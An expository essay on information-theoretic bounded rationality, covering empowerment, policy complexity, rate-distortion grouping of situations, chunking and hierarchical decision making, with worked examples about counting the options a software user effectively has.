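# Abstraction, chunking and hierarchical bounded rationality in estimating human options

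## What does it mean to count the options of a person with limited attention and memory?

People decide with limited attention, memory and time. They cope partly by abstraction, which means treating different situations or actions as if they were the same, and partly by chunking, which means storing a sequence of actions as a unit and starting it with one decision. The study of decisions under such limits is called bounded rationality, and it began to grow quickly with Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. Hierarchical bounded rationality concerns decisions made in levels, with a broad choice first and the details after. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have built measures of how many options an agent has, which mostly count what the agent's body and surroundings permit. Anyone who applies such a measure to a person has to decide how to treat options that the person has forgotten,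 has never noticed, or could find only after ten minutes of looking.

Suppose a program's manual lists 64 commands, and a log of one person's keystrokes shows that they used six of them this year. Neither number seems right as a count of the person's options. They may know another dozen commands that they had no reason to use this year, and they could probably find some of the others in a menu.

Real software shows the same spread. McGrenere and Moore (2000), in *Are We All In the Same "Bloat"?*, interviewed 53 users of Microsoft Word 97 about the 265 functions visible on its default screen. The average participant knew what 135 of them did, used 72, and used 40 at least once a month, while one participant used only eight. The figure of 135 overstates what people could carry out, since participants only had to know in general terms what a function was for. The gap between the functions a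 program offers and those people can use also tends to widen as the program ages. Li, Matejka and colleagues (2015), in *Deploying CommunityCommands*, showed that the number of commands in the drafting program AutoCAD had grown steadily, and noted that users don't benefit from commands they don't know about.

### Measuring choice in bits

Information theory supplies the units. Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is before anyone makes it:

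H(A) = −Σ p(a) log2 p(a)

Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits, and each doubling of the number of actions adds one bit. The entropy is lower if a person chooses some actions more often than others. For example, if they pick one of four actions half the time, another a quarter of the time, and the other two an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If S is the situation a person faces and A is the action they take, then I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S), where H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the situation is known. If four situations come up equally often, a person who takes a different action in each has an I(S;A) of 2 bits. A person who takes one action in the first two situations and another in the other two has 1 bit. A person who chooses among four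 actions by rolling a four-sided die has 0 bits, even though the entropy of their actions is still 2 bits.

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Four buttons with four distinct results make a channel with a capacity of 2 bits. If two of the buttons do the same thing, the capacity drops to log2 3, or 1.58 bits. Unreliability also reduces capacity. Two reliable buttons with different results have a capacity of 1 bit, but if each works only nine times in ten and otherwise does the other's job, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits. People can be channels too. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which listeners had to name tones by number. The information in their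 answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, or roughly six tones, even when the experimenter used more.

### Empowerment and its ideal user

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used channel capacity to measure an agent's control. They defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the sequence of an agent's next n actions to its sensor readings n steps later. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has one bit.

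Klyubin and colleagues' simplest example is an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log2 5 for one step, log2 13 for two and log2 61 (5.93 bits) for five. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but these end in only 61 cells, and empowerment depends on the number of cells. They then add a box that the agent can push. Near the box, five-step empowerment rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. If the agent has no sensor for the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

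So the measure accounts for limits on what the agent can perceive, but not for limits on what it can remember, look up or work out. Capacity is a maximum over every possible way of choosing inputs, and it depends only on the channel. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, describes an imagined agent with “free will” that can perform any sequence of actions. For a program with 64 commands and 64 distinguishable results, that agent has a capacity of 6 bits. With two commands in a row, it may have up to 12. This capacity is the same for a user who knows six commands and for the engineer who wrote the program.

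One fix is to count only the commands a person uses, which leaves log2 6, or 2.58 bits. For the average participant in the Word study, if we crudely assume that every function has its own result, this would lower the figure from 8.05 bits for all 265 functions to 5.32 for the 40 in regular use. But any such cut-off treats a command the person would find in four seconds the same as one they have never heard of. A better count needs a model in which some options are harder to reach than others.

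### A chooser who pays for information

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, set out such a model. The chooser starts from a default policy, p0(a): the probability of each action before the person has taken in anything about the present situation. Looking at the situation and adapting to it takes effort, and the model measures that effort by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

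D(p‖p0) = Σ p(a|s) log [p(a|s) / p0(a)]

The divergence is zero when people do what they would have done anyway, and it grows as they shift towards actions that the default makes rare. The chooser then maximises expected value minus (1/β) times this divergence. The parameter β, which physicists know as an inverse temperature, sets the exchange rate. When β is low, information is expensive. The best policy is

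p(a|s) = p0(a) exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

where U(s,a) is the value of action a in situation s, and Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

The formula can be applied to a person who has to renumber the headings of a long document. By default they retype the numbers by hand 70% of the time, paste from an older file 20% of the time and use the automatic numbering command 10% of the time. These actions have values of 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

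| β | Retype (value 1) | Paste (value 2) | Automatic (value 3) | Expected value | Divergence from default, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 25% | 21% | 1.67 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 35% | 27% | 37% | 2.02 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 2.88 | 2.64 |
| → ∞ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.32 |

At β = 0 the person sticks with the default regardless of the values. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the best action whatever the default, like the perfectly rational chooser in textbooks. The first gains in value require less information than the later ones. At the top of the table, a tenth of a bit adds 0.27 of value, while at the bottom the last 0.12 takes two thirds of a bit.

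The last column can also be read in terms of how many ideas a person has to consider. If ideas come to mind at the rates given by p0, and the person rejects them until one is good enough, someone who will accept only automatic numbering needs ten ideas on average, which is 2 to the power 3.32. Genewein and colleagues show that, in general, the divergence sets a lower bound on the number of candidates such a person has to consider.

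The model doesn't require people to calculate divergences in their heads. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), the agent samples possible choices at random and stops when its resources run out, and an outside observer would see the trade-off in its behaviour. The model does rest on a substantive assumption, that people spend more mental effort the more closely they fit their actions to what they believe about the world. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) call this assumption central to their own version in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*. The model also leaves open where the default comes from. If the default is the best one for the mix of situations a person meets, the model becomes a case of rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of the best performance achievable with a given number of bits.

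Now go back to the 64 commands. Suppose the default puts 15% on each of the six familiar commands and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 58. Give the person a reason to want exactly one command, worth 1 where all the others are worth 0. At β = 3 they pick it 78% of the time if it is one of the six and 3% of the time if it is not. At β = 8 the figures are above 99% and 84%. Call the outcomes that a person can reliably bring about, with the capacity and knowledge they have, their effective options. This person has about six of them when information is dear and something close to 64 when it is cheap, and the software is the same in both cases. (The numbers are invented, and another default would move the line.)

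The formula also implies that a command with a default probability of exactly zero stays at zero for every β, so no amount of concentration helps a person use a command they don't know exists. It follows too that a keystroke log is poor evidence of how many options a person has. In the bottom row of the table, the person only ever uses automatic numbering because it is always the best choice for that job, so a log would show one command even though all three are available to them. To count a person's options, we have to ask what they would manage to do if they wanted something else.

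### Grouping situations, grouping actions, chunking sequences

So far we have treated every situation and every action as a separate item. People simplify more than that, and the words “abstraction” and “chunking” cover several ways of simplifying, which affect the count differently.

One way to cope with limited attention and memory is to group situations. An office worker who handles invoices, quotes and receipts with a single template has put three situations into one category. (X will stand for such a category, or for any upper-level choice.) Genewein and colleagues argue that any decision maker with low capacity has to do this, because someone who can adapt only a little to their input must respond to different inputs in much the same way. The worker still has every command but matches them less closely to each case. If four equally common situations fall into two categories, and the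 person acts on the category alone, I(S;A) can't exceed one bit.

People can also group the actions available to them at one moment, as a menu does. Splitting 64 commands into eight menus of eight replaces one 6-bit choice with two 3-bit choices. The total is still 6 bits, and the user can still reach the same commands, at least if they know which menu to open. We can't tell from the number of bits alone whether people find the two small choices easier than the large one.

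Chunking actions means grouping successive steps into one unit. Someone who has learned “select everything, copy, open a new file, paste” as one movement starts it with one decision. Choosing one of sixteen stored sequences takes 4 bits, compared with 24 bits for choosing four commands freely from 64. But the person has only sixteen of the nearly 17 million possible four-command sequences ready. A macro also groups steps, but a tool or an assistant offers it, so the person does not need to have learned them.

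Empowerment can understate the value of a macro. A macro that takes as long to run as the commands inside it adds nothing to the options of an ideal user, who could have issued those commands anyway. But for an actual user, the macro may be the only way to get the result those commands produce.

The idea of a chunk goes back to Miller, who noticed that memory for lists, unlike the naming of tones, is limited by the number of items rather than the number of bits. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry 23 bits. A fixed limit of 23 bits would allow only two or three random words, but people can repeat about five. With practice, people learn to group material into larger items, or chunks. A novice telegraph operator hears dots and dashes where an experienced one hears words, and the psychologist Sidney Smith, after drilling himself to rename binary digits in groups, could repeat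 about 40 of them, while untrained people repeat nine. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed real middle-game positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who put about 16, eight and four pieces back correctly. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage vanished. From earlier results of the same kind, Chase and Simon had reasoned that a master holds about five chunks of four or five pieces each. Miller himself suspected that the famous seven was a coincidence. Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), put the limit at three to five chunks, and Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still give three or four. But Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list studies that arrive at six or seven. Part of the dispute is over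 whether to count the procedures a person keeps active as well as the facts.

These experiments tested people's recall of digits and chess pieces. The claim that people store sequences of actions in the same way needs separate evidence.

### What an assistant does with the count

The choice of measure matters in practice when a machine acts on it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that AI systems should “softly” maximise human power, favouring actions that leave people with more of it without always choosing the top-scoring one. Their system uses a model of how people would behave under each of many possible goals, without trying to learn which goals they have. It calculates how likely each person would be to reach each goal, then combines these probabilities into a logarithmic score for that person, called goal-attainment power.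 A person who can with certainty attain any one of k goals scores log2 k bits. Heitzig and Potham fault the empowerment literature for leaving out bounded rationality. Their own measure can account for it, but only through the model of human behaviour, which they take as given.

If that model describes an ideal user, adding 64 more commands to the program, each with its own result, raises the person's score from 6 bits to 7, so the assistant has a reason to add them. But the person who uses six commands gains almost nothing and may have more trouble finding those six. In the Word study, 59% of participants agreed that they had a hard time finding functions they didn't use regularly.

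An assistant could just as easily undercount a person's options. If it counted only the six commands in the keystroke log, it would conclude that deleting the other 58 would not reduce the person's options. When McGrenere and Moore asked participants a similar question, only about a quarter wanted just the functions they already used, and half said it was important to them to keep discovering new ones.

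## How does the cost of information lead a decision maker to group situations?

So far the default policy has been whatever habits a person has, but some habits fit a person's circumstances better than others. An office worker who always opens the invoice template first loses little if nearly every document is an invoice, and more if half of them are quotes. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, worked out which default is best on average. With that default, the cost of information leads the decision maker to group situations. Grouping saves work here, although in engineering it usually counts as extra work.

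### The best default

Let p(s) be the probability of situation s. Averaged over situations, the chooser's objective is

Σₛ p(s) [ Σₐ p(a|s) U(s,a) − (1/β) D(p(a|s)‖p0(a)) ]

Only the divergence depends on the default. Now write p(a) = Σₛ p(s) p(a|s) for how often the decision maker takes action a overall. Since log [p(a|s)/p0(a)] equals log [p(a|s)/p(a)] plus log [p(a)/p0(a)], the average divergence splits into two parts:

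Σₛ p(s) D(p(a|s)‖p0(a)) = I(S;A) + D(p(a)‖p0(a))

The mutual information I(S;A) doesn't depend on the default. The other part is never negative, and it is zero only when p0(a) = p(a). So the best default is the marginal p(a), which gives each action the probability with which it is taken overall. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, call the other part the slack between habit and behaviour. If the office worker handles invoices and quotes equally often but has a default that puts 90% on the invoice template, the slack is 0.74 bits per document.

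With the best default in place, the slack disappears and the problem becomes

maximise E[U] − I(S;A)/β

This is the rate-distortion problem, with lost utility as the distortion and I(S;A) as the rate. Researchers who use this mutual information to measure cognitive effort call it policy complexity. The derivation still assumes that a closer fit takes more effort, an assumption that *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) also adopts for speech.

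A decision maker can lower I(S;A) only by making its actions depend less on the situation. It can do this by acting more randomly or by giving several situations the same response. Which is better depends on whether one response works tolerably well in all of those situations.

### Solving for the policy

Two equations describe the solution:

p(a|s) = p(a) exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

p(a) = Σₛ p(s) p(a|s)

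The policy depends on the default, which is itself an average of the policy. The usual way to solve for both is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published separately in 1972 for problems in communication. The algorithm starts with any default that gives every action some probability, computes the best policy for it, averages that policy over situations to get a new default, and repeats. For this problem, it provably converges to the best solution.

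Genewein and Braun's smallest example has two equally likely tasks and four actions. One action is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, and another is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A compromise is worth 0.7 in both, and the fourth action is worth 0 in both. With β = 1 and a starting probability of 25% for each action, the compromise has 30% after one round, each specialised action has 28% and the useless one has 15%. The compromise reaches 96% after 50 rounds and 100% in the limit. The decision maker then does the same thing in both tasks, so I(S;A) is zero. At β = 100, they always take the specialised action that fits the task, which requires one bit.

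We can calculate the β at which the change happens. In this symmetric example, each round multiplies an action's share by the average of exp(βU) over the two tasks, up to a common factor. The compromise's share therefore keeps growing as long as exp(0.7β) is larger than (exp(β) + 1)/2, which is true up to β ≈ 1.8. In Genewein and Braun's simulation, the change happens at about the same value.

The change is abrupt. Just below 1.8 the compromise takes all the probability, and just above it the two specialised actions share it. At the tie itself, any mixture of the two ways of behaving does equally well. *A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions* (2022) solves nearly the same problem, except that the two situations come up 40% and 60% of the time. The curve of expected utility against bits then has a straight section, from a utility of about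 0.75 to 0.86, where every point has the same β. A person who faces a fixed price per bit would jump from one end of such a section to the other, while a person with a fixed limit on bits could stop in the middle by acting one way on some occasions and the other way on the rest.

The algorithm needs more and more rounds as β approaches a value where the number of responses in use changes, as Agmon, Benger and colleagues (2021) proved in *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems*. Their proof covers cases where the new response enters gradually, but the algorithm also slows down in the two-task example. At β = 1.79, bringing the compromise to 96% takes about 2,300 rounds instead of 50.

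### A shop that recommends by category

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the same effect with more levels. In their simulation, a shop recommends an item based on which of 13 items a customer has bought. The items fall into four categories, such as computers and fruit, and the categories into two super-categories, electronics and food. Each purchase has one specific matching recommendation, such as a laptop sleeve for a laptop or cream for strawberries, which is worth 3 after that purchase and nothing after any other. The best-seller for the purchased item's category is worth 2.2, and the best-seller for its super-category is worth 1.6.

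At β = 1.3, the system recommends the category's best-seller for all but three of the items, although it was not instructed to group items by category. It could have made a specific recommendation for every item, but for most items the extra 0.8 of utility didn't justify the extra information.

As β rises from zero, the system moves from one recommendation for all purchases, through several levels of abstraction, to a separate recommendation for each purchase. Expected utility and mutual information climb steeply at the same few values of β. Between these values, the entropy of the recommendations, H(A), stays flat. The system keeps using the same set of recommendations but matches them to purchases more consistently.

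### Twelve animals, worked by hand

A symmetric version of this problem can be solved with a calculator. Suppose someone has to identify an animal that is equally likely to be any of twelve specimens, which are grouped into six categories of two and three super-categories. Correctly naming the specimen ("beagle") earns 1, the category ("dog") 0.8, and the super-category ("mammal") 0.6. Wrong answers earn nothing. An experiment used the same payoffs for people judging how round ellipses were.

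Take a level with N names, each paying u when correct. By symmetry, the best default within the level gives each name a probability of 1/N. For any animal, one name pays u and the other N − 1 pay nothing, so Z(s) = (exp(βu) + N − 1)/N. Putting the best policy back into the objective leaves (1/β) ln Z(s), so the value of the level, after paying for information, is

(1/β) ln [(exp(βu) + N − 1)/N]

| β | Super-category (3 names) | Category (6 names) | Specimen (12 names) | Best level | Correct answers at best level | Bits used at best level |
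|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.329 | 0.327 | 0.317 | Super-category | 75% | 0.53 |
| 3.2 | 0.337 | 0.342 | 0.339 | Category | 72% | 1.08 |
| 3.4 | 0.345 | 0.357 | 0.361 | Specimen | 73% | 1.82 |

Mixing levels never beats the best single level, because the Z(s) of a mixture is a weighted average of the Z(s) values of its levels. The chooser therefore switches from three names to six at β ≈ 3.05 and from six to twelve at β ≈ 3.28. The share of correct answers hardly changes across these switches, but the information used more than triples.

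These figures are calculated from the model, not observed in people. Real people may not switch this sharply, because at β = 3 someone who answered with categories instead of super-categories would lose less than half a percent of the value and probably wouldn't notice.

The calculation matters for counting options because the number of groups in someone's behaviour depends partly on what the situation is worth to them. The parameter β appears only in the product βu, apart from the overall factor 1/β, which is the same for every level. Raising all the payoffs by 13% therefore has the same effect on behaviour as raising β from 3 to 3.4. A person who says only "mammal", "reptile" and "bird" when little is at stake may name all twelve specimens, with some mistakes, when the stakes are slightly higher.

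### Groups follow utility, not resemblance

The model groups situations when the same action earns a high reward in them. The calculations do not measure how alike two animals or two purchases are. If the reward for naming a category were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the chooser would not use categories at any β. They would go straight from three names to twelve at β ≈ 3.17, even though the animals would be just as alike as before.

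Genewein and Braun give an example in which the grouping does not lower the score. The decision maker colours cells on a three-by-three grid. In one task, the score is the number of coloured cells, but one row and one column must stay white, so the best patterns have four coloured cells. In another task, any pattern with exactly four coloured cells gets the top score. In a third, any pattern with an even number of coloured cells scores that number, so the best patterns have eight.

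At β = 10, the decision maker has plenty of capacity. It uses the same patterns for the first two tasks and different ones for the third. All 126 patterns with four coloured cells are perfect for the second task, but the decision maker uses only the nine that also suit the first. Using the other 117 would raise the mutual information without raising the score.

### When perception costs information too

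In the models above, the decision maker sees the situation perfectly and pays only for acting on it. In what Genewein and colleagues call the serial model, perception has a price as well. The situation S gives rise to a percept X, and the action A depends on the percept alone. The objective is

E[U] − I(S;X)/β₁ − I(X;A)/β₂

where β₁ sets the price of perceiving and β₂ the price of choosing. The usual design for such a system is a sensor that reports the world as accurately as it can, followed by a decision. Here the best percept follows the familiar formula:

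p(x|s) = p(x) exp(β₁F(s,x)) / Z(s)

F(s,x) = Σₐ p(a|x) U(s,a) − (1/β₂) D(p(a|x)‖p(a))

F(s,x) replaces utility. It measures how well the actions that follow percept x would do in situation s, minus the cost of selecting them. Two situations tend to share a percept if the same actions suit both. The action stage then chooses actions by their average utility over all the situations that could have produced the percept.

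Their example is an animal that meets other animals of different sizes. Small ones (sizes 2, 3 and 4) are prey with poor hearing, so sneaking up on them works well. Medium ones (6, 7 and 8) are prey that hear well, so waiting in ambush is better. Large ones (10, 11 and 12) are predators, and the only sensible response is to flee. The animal also has special hunting methods that suit particular small prey.

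When the penalty on information is low at both stages, the best percept carries about two bits. It distinguishes the small animals from one another but identifies the others only as medium or large. So the animal perceives sizes 6 and 8 as the same and sizes 8 and 10 as different, though both pairs are two units apart. Genewein and colleagues compared this with an ordinary noisy sensor that also carried two bits but confused neighbouring sizes regardless of what they meant for the animal. The noisy sensor led to lower expected utility.

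When the information used to choose an action was penalized more heavily (β₂ = 1 instead of 10), the animal no longer used different hunting methods for small and medium prey, so the best percept distinguished only predators from prey. The noisy sensor achieved the same expected utility, about 3, but carried information that the animal never used. When perception was penalized heavily and choice lightly, the best percept again separated mainly predators from prey, but it achieved higher expected utility than a noisy sensor with the same number of bits.

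In any arrangement of this kind, I(S;A) cannot exceed the information in either stage. A person who cannot tell two file formats apart gains nothing from knowing a separate command for each. Likewise, if they have only one command for both formats, learning the difference is not worth the effort.

### Grouping states in longer tasks

Most activities consist of many decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from rewards, call a situation a state, and the grouping of states state abstraction. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, asked how many groups an agent needs to perform about as well as an expert whose behaviour it can observe. They wanted to minimise the number of groups plus β times the value lost relative to the expert. They knew of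 no efficient way to do that directly, so they minimised a related quantity:

H(X) + β E[D(πE(a|s)‖πX(a|x))]

Here X is the group that state s belongs to, πE is the expert's policy and πX is a policy that depends only on the group. They proved that a function of this quantity is an upper bound on the original objective. The algorithm is similar to Blahut-Arimoto, but it guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve.

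They tested it on an 11 by 11 grid that walls divide into four rooms. The agent starts in one corner and gets a reward for reaching the opposite one. With all cells in a single group, the agent lost about 0.45 of value compared with the expert. Two groups were nearly enough to match the expert, and with four the agent solved the task. Each of the four groups corresponded roughly to the cells where the expert makes a particular move, such as up or right. At higher β the algorithm returned five and then nine groups, with no gain in performance.

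Abel and colleagues give two reasons not to always make one group per action: such a grouping doesn't exist when the expert acts partly at random, and very coarse groups can make it harder to learn a new policy. Two groupings that support equally good behaviour now may differ in how well they support later learning, which the experiments didn't measure.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) compresses actions together with states, without using an expert. A scheme that groups only situations can't express that some actions are the same only relative to a situation. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and the left when the right is planted. The method starts with coarse groups and refines them once the remaining error in solving the simplified problem is about as small as the error due to the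 simplification.

In a version of the four-rooms task, it reached optimal performance with effectively 32% of the original state-action pairs, mostly by grouping cells. In a taxi task, where picking up and dropping off passengers matter only in certain places, it needed 16%, and most of the reduction came from grouping actions. Both problems are small enough for a computer to list every state. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents built on language models in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. They replaced an agent's full history with a compact summary, which cut its input by up to 71% with almost no loss of success.

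### What the model takes as known

The iteration requires the utility of every action in every situation. The simulated shop has a small table of these utilities, but nobody has such a table for a person at a computer, not even that person. Arumugam and colleagues relax the assumption that the utilities are known by giving the agent uncertain beliefs about its environment. At each moment, a distortion-rate function gives the smallest expected loss the agent can achieve if at most R bits of those beliefs influence its actions. The trade-off between information and performance remains, but it can shift as the agent learns.

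The best default also depends on how often each situation comes up. Genewein and Braun assume that the decision maker knows these frequencies, and they do not count the cost of finding the default. Later work has reduced this problem. Grau-Moya (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, derived a rule that adjusts the default from sampled decisions, and showed that it converges to the rate-distortion solution. Sweeney and colleagues describe a similar process in which an agent builds its default by counting its own past actions. Their version relies on the mix of situations staying the same. Someone who changed jobs would be at a disadvantage until their old habits adjusted to the new work.

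Bits are also an imperfect measure of effort. Genewein and colleagues point out that mutual information gives a lower bound on the processing that any system must do to behave in a certain way. Two people with identical behaviour, and so identical policy complexity, could differ greatly in efficiency. The model captures such differences in 1/β, the weight it gives each bit, which one has to estimate separately.

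Genewein and colleagues also had no proof that their iteration finds the best solution for the multi-stage versions, either the serial model or the two-level medical example, in which an automated system sends patients to specialists. They found that the results sometimes depended on the starting point. In the serial model with a low penalty on information processing, a start that gave each situation nearly its own percept worked much better than a random one. A grouping from such a model may therefore be only a local optimum, and anyone who uses the model to predict how a person groups situations should run it from several starting points.

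## When does splitting a decision into levels save information?

Someone who wants to change how a heading looks can first decide that this is a formatting job and then choose a formatting command. Choosing a category and then an action in this way takes at least as much information, added across both levels, as choosing the action directly, and often more. When levels do help, the benefit must come from something other than a reduction in total information.

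### Why the total can't fall

Suppose a person looks at the situation S, assigns it to a category X, and then looks at the situation again to choose an action A. The first choice uses I(S;X) bits. The second uses I(S;A|X) bits, which is whatever further information about the situation goes into the action once the person has the category. The chain rule of information theory lets us count the information that S shares with the pair of X and A in either order:

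I(S;X) + I(S;A|X) = I(S;A) + I(S;X|A)

The last term is never negative, so the two levels together use at least I(S;A), the information the same behaviour would need without levels.

The excess, I(S;X|A), is the information the category provides about the situation beyond what the action provides. Suppose an office worker receives four kinds of document equally often: urgent invoices, ordinary invoices, urgent letters and ordinary letters. If each kind has its own procedure, sorting invoices from letters takes 1 bit and checking the urgency takes another. Choosing the procedure directly also takes 2 bits, so there is no excess, because the procedure determines the category. If the worker instead emails everything urgent and posts everything else, choosing the action takes only 1 bit. Sorting invoices from letters first would raise the total to 2 bits, and the extra bit would not affect what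 the worker does.

### An agent on a grid

In *Hierarchical Behaviours*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv measured the effect in a simulation. Their agent moves north, east, south or west through a grid with walls and gets a reward when it reaches a goal cell. They searched for the policy that uses the least information about the agent's position while still performing almost perfectly. Without levels, this policy uses 1.268 bits per step.

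They then added an upper level, where the agent chooses one of two categories before choosing a move. When the search penalised only the total information, it eliminated the hierarchy by putting all the information in the lower level and none in the upper choice. Two different search methods gave this result, as we would expect from the chain rule.

Adding a penalty on the busier of the two levels changed the outcome. In the best policy found, the upper level handled 0.831 bits and the lower level 0.975. The total of 1.806 bits was 42% more than without levels, but the busier level handled 23% less than the undivided decision required.

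Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, traced the whole trade-off on a similar grid, where an agent without levels needs 1.39 bits. When the two levels process equal amounts of information, each handles 0.819 bits, for a total of 1.64. The upper level then separates cells where the agent should go east from those where it should go west, and the lower level separates north from south. A move north can follow either upper choice, so the upper choice can't be inferred from the move, and the agent uses more information than the move requires.

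### Two small processors in place of a large one

Whether smaller parts are worth a larger total depends on what limits the decision maker. Genewein and colleagues worked out the best division when each level has its own price. In their serial model, the action depended on the percept alone. In what they call the parallel hierarchy, the second level can look at the situation again, and the objective is

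E[U] − I(S;X)/β₁ − I(S;A|X)/β₃

where β₁ sets the price of choosing a category and β₃ the price of choosing within it. (They keep β₂ for the cost of switching from one category's habits to another's, which this version treats as free.)

Each category comes with its own default policy, the average of what the decision maker does in the situations that fall into it:

p(a|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) p(a|s,x)

Choosing a category means choosing a default to start from. The second level then adjusts that default to the situation, using the same exponential formula as before. A category suits a situation well if its default already favours good actions there and so needs little adjustment.

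Their medical example has one heart disease and two lung diseases, each with two types, making six illnesses. Each type has its own best treatment. If all six are equally common, always choosing the right treatment takes log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. Suppose each available processor can carry at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. A single processor would give some patients a less effective treatment. Two in series would too, because each would have to carry all 2.6 bits. In the parallel hierarchy, one processor sorts the patients into three categories (1.58 bits) and the other works out which of two types each patient has (1 bit), so together they always choose the right treatment.

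This also follows from the chain rule. I(S;A) can be as large as I(S;X) + I(S;A|X), by the same inequality that rules out a lower total, so the capacities of the two levels add up.

The two small processors use as many bits as the single large one, but each bit carries a smaller utility penalty. In the simulation, β is 10 for the large processor and about 15 for the small ones, so the penalty for the same 2.6 bits falls from 0.26 to 0.17 units of utility.

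### When both levels have work to do

If the number of categories is unlimited, the whole decision in this model is made at the level with the smaller penalty for processing information. If that is the choice within a category, the best solution puts everything into one category and the hierarchy disappears. If it is the choice of category and there are enough categories, each illness gets its own and there is nothing left to decide at the second level. This happens in the medical example when the number of categories increases from three to six. The decision is therefore split between the levels only if the upper level has the smaller penalty (β₁ > β₃) and a limited number of categories. The penalties can be almost equal, as in the simulation, where β₁ is 15 and β₃ is 14.999.

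This condition comes partly from how the model sets its limits. It caps the number of categories, but limits the lower level only through a penalty on the information processed there. If the lower level had the smaller penalty and a hard cap of its own, the upper level would have to process whatever exceeded that cap. More generally, the level with the larger penalty is used only when the other has reached its cap.

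Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that efficient processing is scarce, since hardware that runs efficiently is often expensive to build. They leave open whether hierarchies have another justification, for example that the more abstract levels might need little or no relearning when circumstances change. Their iterative method can miss the best solution here too. When processing was slightly more efficient at the lower level, the method sometimes settled on using both levels although using only one would have been better.

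The best categories also depend on how common each situation is. In another version of the example, there is too little capacity to find the right treatment for every type, so some patients get a general treatment for their disease. When all six types are equally common, the three categories are the heart disease and the two lung diseases. The general treatment works less well for the heart disease than for the others, so all the second-level effort goes into telling the two heart types apart. When heart disease becomes more common, each heart type gets its own category and the two lung diseases share the third, even though a medical textbook would classify the illnesses the same way in both cases.

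### Larger teams

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) extends the model to teams of up to ten decision makers working in up to three steps. In one example, a call centre gets 24 kinds of call, divided into three topics, each with two subtopics of four calls. The best answer to a call is worth 1. An answer meant for another call in the same subtopic is worth 0.85, one from the topic's other subtopic is worth 0.7, and one from a different topic is worth 0.

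In the example, someone who always gave the best answer would need 4.6 bits. The first person to hear the call can handle 1.6 bits, just enough to tell three topics apart, and everyone else can handle only 0.1. In one of the best arrangements, the first person identifies the topic, then one of three colleagues passes the call to one of six specialists, who chooses from only four answers. Most of the value comes from the early bits, which identify the topic. A random answer from the right topic is worth 0.79 on average, compared with 0.26 for a random answer from the whole list.

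In a strict hierarchy, each branch leads to its own specialists, so nobody further down can repair a wrong first choice, however capable they are. When Gottwald and Braun cut the first person's capacity to 1 bit and gave one colleague 0.5, the strict hierarchies did worse than a team in which two people listen to each call and jointly decide which specialist gets it. Letting the second step send calls to any specialist helps. In a test where the first person had 0.4 bits and the three colleagues 2.6 each, the best solution for this design was to ignore the first person.

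Gottwald and Braun also compared all the designs on twelve abstract tasks under almost 150 sets of capacity limits. Teams with a few coordinators and many specialists did best on average, and in all the top designs the specialists could observe the situation directly. When one or two members had more capacity than the rest, a single capable member working alone also did well. They point out that most members had equal capacities in these tests, which favours designs that share the work evenly.

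They also show that if the last decision maker can already see the situation, telling them the category is redundant unless it changes the default they start from. In this model, if a person can see the problem clearly, a label such as "formatting" helps only if it changes which commands come to mind.

### Holding a decision for several steps

These examples all treat each decision separately, but in most activities the situation changes only a little from one step to the next, so what a person noticed a moment ago is still useful. Van Dijk calculated that, on his grid, an agent with a complete memory of its past needs only 0.064 bits of new information a step, compared with 1.39 bits for one that forgets everything. More than 95% of what the forgetful agent takes in is therefore redundant. An agent that remembers only its last move needs 1.14 bits. These figures count only the information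 the agent takes in from its surroundings. Van Dijk notes that complete memory may be unrealistic, and that the resources it requires might outweigh the savings.

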